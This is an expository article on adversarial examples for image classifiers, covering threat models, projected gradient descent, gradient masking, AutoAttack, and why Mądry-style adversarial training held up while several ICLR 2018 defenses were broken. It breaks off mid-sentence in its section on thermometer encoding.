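# Adversarial defenses that survived adaptive attacks, and what set them apart

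## Adversarial examples, threat models and what it means for a defense to survive

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within set limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph. The attacker changes it too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes) that had labelled it correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did this to GoogLeNet, a well-known classifier of the time, with changes no larger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

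A defense is a change to a model, or to its training, that is meant to stop such attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the literature on the subject at more than 3,000 papers, and most of the defenses in it were later broken. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs generated during training, is the one exception that Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) make among defenses supported by tests rather than proofs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, they write that the others "all end up broken without exception." Whether a defense counts as broken depends on the robustness originally claimed for it.

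### Threat models and budgets

A defense's threat model states what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false. An attacker free to do anything could replace the input photograph with a different one or flip bits in the model's weights.

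The attacker's goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one chosen wrong answer (a targeted attack). The threat model usually limits the attacker to a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change to an input that it allows. The meaning of ε depends on how the size of a change is measured. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is its largest entry in absolute value, so under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker may alter every value in the image, but none by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so under an ℓ2 budget the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

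Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets each value change by up to eight levels. This is the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack, uses it alongside an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The two budgets measure size differently. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

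Nearly all the work discussed here assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model's architecture, weights and defense. The assumption comes from cryptography, where designers publish the algorithm and keep secret only a key that they can easily replace. If a defense draws fresh random numbers each time it runs, the attacker knows their distribution but not the numbers drawn.

An attack must also stay within the threat model to count against a defense. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a defense is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, an adversarial example that exceeds that limit but is small in the ℓ∞ norm does not break the defense, though it may be worth knowing about.

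Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried.

### Why small changes matter

A linear model shows how a change of eight levels in 255 can matter at all. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and decides between two classes according to whether the total clears a threshold. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε raises each input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each input that has a negative weight by ε, so that every change pushes the score the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues give the total shift as ε times the average weight size times the number of inputs:

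8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

Each input contributes at most about 0.0003. Random noise of the same size typically produces a shift of only about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the attack's, because its contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. This is why training on noise is a poor defense. In one of their experiments, a handwritten-digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of attacked images, and training it on randomly perturbed images left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

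Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the line from an image to its attacked version and found significantly more non-linearity there than in random directions. The arithmetic still explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks fail.

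### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the attacker cannot read the best change off the weights, and has to search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the field's main attack. For an ℓ∞ budget each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

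xₜ is the altered image after t steps, y is its correct label and θ is the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the correct label. Training lowers the loss, while the attack raises it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the direction, plus or minus one, so that every value moves by the full step size α. An ℓ∞ budget allows this because it limits only the largest change to any one value. After each step, the projection Proj returns the image to the allowed region, which for ℓ∞ means clipping. With a budget of eight levels and steps of two, a colour value that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108. For ℓ2, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking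 signs, and projects onto a ball.

The fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful evaluators run it several times. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, though they could not exclude rare, isolated points of much higher loss. They also used PGD to generate the images for adversarial training.

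A robust accuracy figure means little without a description of the attack used to measure it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines robust accuracy as accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack, and warns that such results are particularly sensitive to how the evaluator configures the attack.

### Gradient masking and its remedies

PGD needs a gradient that shows it how to change the input. Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. It can happen by accident. A classifier produces a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. If all the scores are multiplied by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but the probability that the model gives its top class now rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual training loss (cross-entropy) rounds to zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, although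 all the adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and simply dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several signs of gradient masking. They include an attack without gradients that succeeds more often than one with them, a single-step attack that succeeds more often than a many-step one, and an attack that fails on some images even with no limit on how much it can change them.

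The same paper describes the two standard remedies. The first, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, is for defenses that contain a step with no usable derivative, such as compressing the image as a JPEG before classifying it. The attacker runs the model forwards with the compression in place, but on the backward pass, which computes the gradient, replaces the compression with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Since a compressed image looks much like the original, this function can simply return the image unchanged. The gradients are slightly wrong and the attack needs more steps, but it usually succeeds. The second remedy, Expectation over Transformation, is for defenses that randomly resize, crop or add noise to the image. A gradient from one random draw suits only that draw, so the attacker follows the average gradient over many draws. Averaging also works when the randomness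 is inside the network. Against a defense that randomly switches off neurons in each layer, Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws gave useful gradients. Zhang and colleagues used up to 100 against a defense that adds random noise to the image.

### AutoAttack

Many early evaluations went wrong because they used a single attack with badly chosen settings. In response, Croce and Hein created AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without tuning.

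Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, they halve the step and resume from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of score differences that stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 1,000. The second version also targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, checks the model's output scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

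AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. A model by Xiao and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 79.28% and a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, shows why this matters. The two PGD versions reduced its accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. FAB found no adversarial examples, leaving it at 79.28%. A real attacker needs only one method to work on each image, so AutoAttack takes the worst result per image rather than the average over the four attacks, which would be 43%. This gives a robust accuracy of 18.50%, lower than any single attack achieved, because the PGD versions succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed.

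The 18.50% figure still overstated the defense's robustness. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had beaten the three attacks that do, which is a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues therefore ran it from 30 starting points instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy left by the other three attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points.

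The tool is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard test behind RobustBench, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it pushed nearly every classifier without robust training below 10% accuracy. But Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test. It does not replace an adaptive attack, which is designed against one particular defense after that defense is fully specified. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) argues that designing such attacks cannot be automated.

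The defense that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2024 bears them out. It feeds a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers with an unusual voting rule. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues replaced the voting rule with a plain average in a copy of the model, attacked that copy using gradients averaged over the randomness, and then used the resulting images against the real model. Its accuracy fell to about 11%.

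### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack on an image proves that the model is not robust there, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, the share of inputs the model would get right under every change within the budget. Computing the exact share is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice the tightness of the bound depends on the strength of the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) scores attacks by how close each comes to the smallest successful change found by any of the tested attacks, though a smaller one may exist.

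An evaluation can also go wrong if the attack exceeds the bound. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' study, a bug measured each attack stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the total change grew to as much as ten times ε. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's two authors, found the error. The 11% figure comes from the corrected attack, for which Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

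A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's prediction on a given input. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate, is a lower bound on true robustness, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. In the linear model above, no change within 8/255 can shift the score by more than 0.96, so an input that clears the threshold by 1.2 has a certificate. An input that clears it by 0.5 has an adversarial example, provided its values can change enough without leaving the valid range. When all inputs meet that condition, the two bounds are equal for this model.

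In deep networks, the lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attacks usually do not meet. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, describes certification as finding the smallest lead that the correct class can have over any other class anywhere in the allowed region. If that lead is above zero, the input is safe. Finding it exactly is NP-complete, so methods for larger networks compute an underestimate. When they fail to certify an input, either the input is vulnerable or the estimate is too loose. The gap between the bounds can still be small. For one network trained with certification in mind, on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, Croce and Hein report a certified accuracy of 93.32% and a robust accuracy under attack of 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two. Carlini and colleagues note that a certificate covers only the inputs it was computed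 for, so it proves nothing about new ones.

### When a claim has held

From here on, a robustness claim "held" if later attacks within its threat model lowered the claimed figure by only a few percentage points. The claim for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model held, since AutoAttack lowered its reported robust accuracy only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Xiao and colleagues' claim, which lost 45 points, did not. A claim that nobody has seriously attacked has neither held nor failed.

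A defense's claim can hold up under attack even if the claimed robustness is low. Athalye and colleagues attacked a variant of adversarial training whose designers claimed only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015. Athalye and colleagues could not lower that figure, because the designers had already run a strong attack on their own model. Mądry and colleagues' method gives over 70% accuracy at the same budget. At the larger budget of 8/255, however, an attacker can fool a model trained with that method on more than half of all test images.

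A model can be unsafe against attackers outside the threat model even if the defense's claim held. Training on ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of change, and Croce and colleagues say that a good RobustBench score does not guarantee safety in deployment. Carlini and colleagues defend these narrow budgets by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too, but they admit that a model that passes may still fail under realistic conditions. An attacker who rotates the photograph, or sticks a printed patch on the object in it, is outside the ℓ∞ budget. A defense that fails against that attacker may be useless in practice, but its claim about ℓ∞ changes is still correct.

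## Adversarial training with projected gradient descent

Researchers were already training classifiers on attacked images before 2017, but they often generated those images with a single gradient step, and models trained that way had no resistance to attacks that took more steps. Mądry and colleagues generated the images with projected gradient descent, which takes many steps. They first defined which attacks a model should withstand, then derived the training method from that definition. Later attacks have lowered the robust accuracy of their released models by only a few percentage points.

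### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss low, on average, over unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that keep the average loss low after an attacker has made the worst change that the threat model allows:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes. For CIFAR-10 it contains every δ that moves each colour value by at most 8/255. E is the average over images x and their correct labels y. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner problem, which is to attack a fixed network as effectively as possible. The outer problem is to choose weights for which even the best attack achieves little. Statisticians have studied objectives of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

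The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. If the true inner maximum of this loss for an image is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability under every allowed change, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. Mądry and colleagues therefore wrote of a "guarantee". But an attack finds only some high value of the loss, and the true maximum may be higher, so PGD training would give a guarantee only if PGD solved the inner problem exactly.

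For CIFAR-10 the training loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget of eight levels.
3. Run seven steps of PGD against the network's current weights, with a step size of two levels.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images and their original, correct labels.
5. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

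The network trains only on adversarially perturbed images. Because the weights change after every batch, the attack has to run again on each new batch, and images generated early in training would be of little use later. One random starting point per image is enough, since each image gets a new one the next time it comes up.

### Danskin's theorem

Steps 4 and 5 treat the attacked image like a fixed training image. This looks like a mistake because the worst change δ depends on the weights, and the gradient in step 4 ignores this dependence.

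Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, gives conditions under which the gradient calculation can ignore how the worst-case change to the input depends on the weights. Suppose that the set S of allowed changes δ is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is continuous in both the weights and δ. If exactly one change δ* maximizes the loss at the current weights, then the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss with δ held fixed at δ*.

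A toy example with one weight shows why. The loss is 2θδ − δ², and the attacker can choose any δ between −5 and 5. Near θ = 3, the attacker's best choice is δ = θ, which makes the worst-case loss θ². Its slope at θ = 3 is 6. If δ is fixed at 3 and only θ varies, the loss is 6θ − 9, and its slope is also 6. The slopes match because the loss is flat in δ at its maximum, so the small shift in the attacker's best choice as θ changes has no first-order effect.

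Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. They contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and max-pooling units, which keep the largest of several values. Both create points where the loss has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because these points form a set of measure zero and training will practically never land exactly on one.

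A more serious gap is that PGD finds local maxima, while Danskin's theorem requires a global one. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" responds by applying the theorem to a smaller region around the point that PGD found, in which that point is the true maximum. This guarantees that the weight update makes progress against that particular adversarial example, but not against a worse one elsewhere in the perturbation budget.

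The proof in their appendix also doesn't account for ties. They show that moving the weights along the computed gradient raises the worst-case loss, and conclude that moving them the opposite way must lower it. That doesn't follow when several changes to the input are equally bad. Suppose the loss is θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is the absolute value of θ. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximizer. If the attack returns δ = 1, the slope is 1 and training lowers θ to, say, −0.1. The worst-case loss then rises from 0 to 0.1, because δ = −1 is now the better attack. Exact ties are presumably rare in practice, but near-ties are not, since the experiments in the same paper found many separate maxima of almost equal loss.

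So the theorem makes it plausible that the training loop works, but doesn't prove it. The better evidence is that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout training on both datasets.

### How well PGD solves the inner problem

A deep network's loss can have many separate peaks as its input varies, so a search that climbs from one starting point may stop at a low one. Earlier researchers had considered the inner problem intractable and replaced the loss with a linear approximation, which is what the single-step attack uses. Mądry and colleagues measured how much stopping at low peaks mattered by running the search from 100,000 starting points per image. They used five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

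The final losses clustered tightly, but the runs ended at different peaks. These peaks were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. Each image therefore had many different attacks that were about equally strong. All of them were much weaker on the adversarially trained networks.

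This led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that a model robust to PGD is also robust to every first-order attacker, meaning one who uses only gradients of the loss. They compare this restriction to one in cryptography, where designers assume that an attacker can do only a polynomial amount of computation. Gradient methods solve most optimization problems in machine learning, so in their view first-order attackers cover current practice.

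Ten images are a small sample for such a broad conjecture. Similar losses also don't guarantee the same outcome, because a slightly higher loss can make the attack succeed when the prediction is already close to flipping. The effect appears in the paper's own MNIST tests, where the adversarially trained network had 93.2% accuracy against one 40-step run of PGD but 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps.

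### Results, model size and cost

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the best network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant "but still far from satisfactory". Several later adversarially trained models on RobustBench have a robust accuracy of about 66%.

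They trained two sizes of network in three ways each, and measured all six on the full set of 10,000 test images:

| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Under single-step attack | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Simple | Single-step attack | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
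| Wide | Single-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The wide network trained on single-step attacks was more accurate on images altered by those attacks than on clean ones, 95.1% against 90.3%, yet PGD fooled it on every test image. A single-step attack produces a very restricted set of changes, and a network can learn to recognize those changes without becoming robust to others. Testing this network only with the attack used to train it would have made the defense look nearly perfect. The PGD-trained networks kept most of their accuracy against attacks with more steps or a different loss function than the one used in training. For the wide PGD-trained network, going from the 7 steps used in training to 20 lowered accuracy only from 50.0% to 45.8%, and an attack whose loss function was based on the difference between class scores left it at 46.8%.

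Attacks generated without access to the network's weights reduced accuracy less. When Mądry and colleagues generated attacks on a separately trained copy of the wide network and applied them to the original, the original's accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had ordinary training, the original's accuracy was 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy.

MNIST was much easier. The budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times as large as for CIFAR-10, and training used 40 attack steps of size 0.01. The network's clean accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 89.3%. The ordinarily trained network scored 6.4% under a single-step attack.

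The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its weights. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter compares each pixel with a threshold and outputs zero for any pixel below it, so brightening a dark pixel has no effect unless it crosses the threshold. This suits MNIST, where nearly every pixel is close to black or white, but has no obvious counterpart in colour photographs. The network learned the thresholds during training. When the researchers built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled that network on every test image.

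Adversarial training requires a larger network than ordinary training. A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each point from the boxes of other classes, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the points alone. The smallest MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, could learn to classify digits with ordinary training, but it gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. Larger versions of the same design learned to classify digits when trained against PGD.

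On CIFAR-10, the wide network had ten times as many filters as the simple one in most layers, and so roughly a hundred times as many weights in those layers. The extra size added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy, so it did more to limit the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training than to resist attacks. Size also doesn't predict robustness well across different training methods. Croce and Hein tested about 50 models and noted that the larger ones were not necessarily more robust.

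Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as an ordinary weight update. Training with seven attack steps per batch therefore takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with the 40 steps used on MNIST takes about 41 times as much. The trained model needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one of the same size, because the attack happens only during training.

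### The public challenge models

Mądry and colleagues also invited others to break their models, opening a challenge on MNIST in June 2017 and one on CIFAR-10 in July. The challenge networks were trained the same way as those in the paper but are separate networks, so their figures differ slightly. Croce and Hein measured clean accuracies of 98.53% on MNIST and 87.14% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.8% and 87.3% in the paper.

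Each entrant submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images. To enforce the threat model, the organizers ran a script that checked every pixel against the budget before measuring the model's accuracy. On the MNIST challenge page, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) published the training code and architecture but at first kept the weights secret. They also published a cryptographic hash of the weights file so anyone could later verify that the released model was the one entrants had attacked.

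In this first phase, the best MNIST attack used a network trained to generate adversarial examples and reduced accuracy to 92.76%. On the CIFAR-10 page, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) list 63.39% as the lowest accuracy for the same phase. They then released the weights, in October 2017 for MNIST and in December for CIFAR-10, and set up new leaderboards for white-box attacks. Standard PGD immediately reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 47.04%, so about 16 points of its apparent robustness had come from keeping its weights secret.

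The record of white-box attacks since then includes these results:

| Model | Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| | August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| | February 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.42% |
| | August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| | January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| | February 2020 | PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | 88.13% |
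| | October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| | August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| | August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| | 2019 | FAB | 44.51% |
| | 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% |
| | 2020 | PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | 43.99% |
| | 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

In almost four years of attacks, the MNIST model's accuracy under attack fell by 1.62 percentage points, or 162 of the 10,000 test images. The organizers stopped accepting entries in May 2022. The CIFAR-10 model had lost 3.05 points by early 2020, more than half of them to repeated runs of an existing attack. Its starting accuracy of 47.04% was measured by running 20-step PGD once per image. In August 2018 an entrant ran the same attack ten times per image and lowered accuracy to 45.21%. The more sophisticated attacks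 in the table together account for the remaining 1.22 points.

Those attacks still matter for the conjecture about first-order attackers, because several of them use only gradients and find adversarial examples that ordinary PGD misses. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, first tuned plain PGD as well as they could. With 1,000 steps and 180 restarts per image, it reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.51%, and adding more restarts no longer helped.

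Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack aims at each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Ordinary PGD pushes up whichever wrong class is ahead at the starting point, which may be unable to overtake the correct class within the perturbation budget. They illustrate this with a linear classifier with three classes and one input. Raising the input brings one wrong class close to the correct one but never past it, while lowering the input lets the other wrong class overtake it. PGD from a random start moves the wrong way half the time, so two restarts succeed 75% of the time, whereas two runs that each target a different wrong class always succeed. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks behave almost linearly close to the test images, which would explain why the method works well on them. With the same computation as tuned PGD, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 44.05%, and adding runs of ordinary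 PGD lowered it to 44.03%.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, traced the problem to the random starting points. Adversarial training makes a network's class scores insensitive to small changes in the image, so random starting points near an image all produce nearly the same scores. Their method picks a random direction in the space of class scores and takes a few gradient steps to move the scores that way before the attack begins. On an adversarially trained network of their own, this made the scores of different starting points 17 times as far apart on average. The method lowered the CIFAR-10 challenge model's accuracy to 43.99% with 3,200 steps per image, while tuned PGD and MultiTargeted had each used about 180,000.

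Some of the clustering in the 100,000-restart experiment may therefore have occurred because the network produced similar outputs for the different starting points. In one example from Tashiro and colleagues, most of 100 ordinary PGD runs on a CIFAR-10 image failed, while runs from the new starting points found adversarial examples. Gradients can reach higher peaks, contrary to the strict form of the conjecture. But these peaks changed the outcome on only about one test image in a hundred, so the conjecture was close to right as a prediction about accuracy.

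The CIFAR-10 results have also converged. MultiTargeted, the diversified starting points and AutoAttack work in different ways, but their figures are within 0.05 points of one another. When Gowal and colleagues counted an image as correct only if all their attacks failed on it, accuracy stayed at 44.03%. This agreement makes a large hidden weakness unlikely, but only a certificate could prove that the true robust accuracy is near 44%.

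The MNIST model shows a sign of gradient masking, despite its small drop in accuracy. In AutoAttack, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of PGD reduced it only to 90.57%. The thresholds in the first layer are a plausible cause. A pixel below the threshold contributes nothing to the output, so PGD gets no gradient for raising it, even if raising it far enough would help the attack. On the CIFAR-10 model, PGD was the stronger attack, as is usual. Its better version reduced accuracy to 44.28%, compared with 53.10% for Square Attack.

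The masking was mild enough that gradient attacks could overcome it with enough computation. Gowal and colleagues lowered the model's accuracy on MNIST to 88.21% using plain PGD with 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps, and found that the number of restarts mattered far more on this model than the choice of loss function. The initial figure of 89.62% was therefore too high, but later attacks lowered it by less than two points, partly because the organizers had already used 50 restarts to measure it.

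### Larger budgets and other norms

The training objective covers only one set of changes, S, and gives no guarantee against changes outside it. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other budgets without retraining them. Accuracy was the same or better at budgets up to the one used in training, because a smaller budget gives the attacker fewer options. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just above a budget of 0.3. This is the expected failure for a defense built on thresholds, since a slightly larger budget lets the attacker push background pixels over a threshold that had blocked them all.

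No training method could have extended the MNIST result to much larger budgets. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so a classifier cannot tell the digits apart. Mądry and colleagues made this point about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, based only on tests with the single-step attack.

Madry and colleagues were less careful about the ℓ2 norm. They had trained their networks only on ℓ∞ changes, so the objective gave no reason to expect ℓ2 robustness. But after running PGD with an ℓ2 budget, they reported that the MNIST network kept "quite good accuracy" even at ε = 4.5, a change large enough to confuse a person. This claim did not hold. According to Tashiro and colleagues, the 2018 version of the paper acknowledges that gradient masking can make this model look more robust to ℓ2 attacks than it is.

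Their own measurements show roughly how large the error was. They attacked the MNIST challenge model with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a wrong answer. Over the first 1,000 test images, the changes it found averaged 2.2. If more than half of the images had needed a change above 4.5, the average would have been above 2.25, so at least half had an adversarial example within 4.5, the budget at which accuracy was supposed to be good. The attack also relies on gradients, so the true average may be even smaller.

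On the CIFAR-10 challenge model, the same attack with diversified starting points needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.67 to fool it. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every colour value by the full 8/255 makes an ℓ2 change of 1.74, and the model withstands such attackers on about 44% of images. An ℓ2 attacker can fool it with a much smaller ℓ2 change by moving some values by more than 8/255, which the training attack was not allowed to do.

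## Defenses that failed the tests adversarial training passed

Mądry and colleagues presented their method at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The conference accepted eight other papers that argued for robustness to white-box attacks by experiment rather than proof. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defenses under the threat model each paper had set. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The claims for PGD adversarial training and a related method, cascade adversarial training, held up.

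### Nine defenses from one conference

| Defense | Dataset and budget | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | single-step test only | 0% |
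| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | – | 5% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, ε = 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, ℓ2 budget | over 60% | 0% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, ℓ2 budget | over 95% | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | 47% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Results on different datasets are hard to compare because MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, is much harder. But four of the seven broken defenses were tested on the same dataset and with the same budget as the PGD-trained model (0.031 is 8/255 to three decimal places). On their own, those four kept 0% to 9% accuracy, compared with 47% for PGD training.

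Several of the designers hit an obstacle when they attacked their own defense and mistook it for robustness. Random resizing and padding randomly changes each image's size and position before classifying it. Its designers tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked it using the average gradient over the whole range of patterns. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

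PixelDefend replaces each input with a similar image that a generative model considers more probable, then classifies that image. Its designers thought it was impractical to attack the whole procedure, which is so long that gradients vanish on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the replacement, on the backward pass only, as if it left the image unchanged. Combining PixelDefend with PGD training gave no more robustness than PGD training alone.

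Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an input's neighbours are spaced. The researchers who proposed it used it to tell attacked images from clean ones, though they told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense. The detector passed 98% of unaltered images as clean. It also passed 97% of images from an attack that used no knowledge of the detector but altered each image until the classifier was highly confident in the wrong answer.

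Defense-GAN partly withstood attack. It replaces each input with the closest image that a trained image generator can produce, on the theory that the generator produces no adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, and the average change needed was only 1.46 times as large as for an undefended classifier. A perfect search for the closest image would leave these examples unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search is imperfect and tends to change them. An attack on the real system therefore succeeded only 45% of the time, and the remaining robustness came from this flaw in the implementation rather than the idea behind the defense.

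### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, reported raising CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. They started from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, and tried to break the linearity at the input. Their method replaces each colour value x with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks that the mercury in a thermometer has passed. With l levels, the k-th digit is

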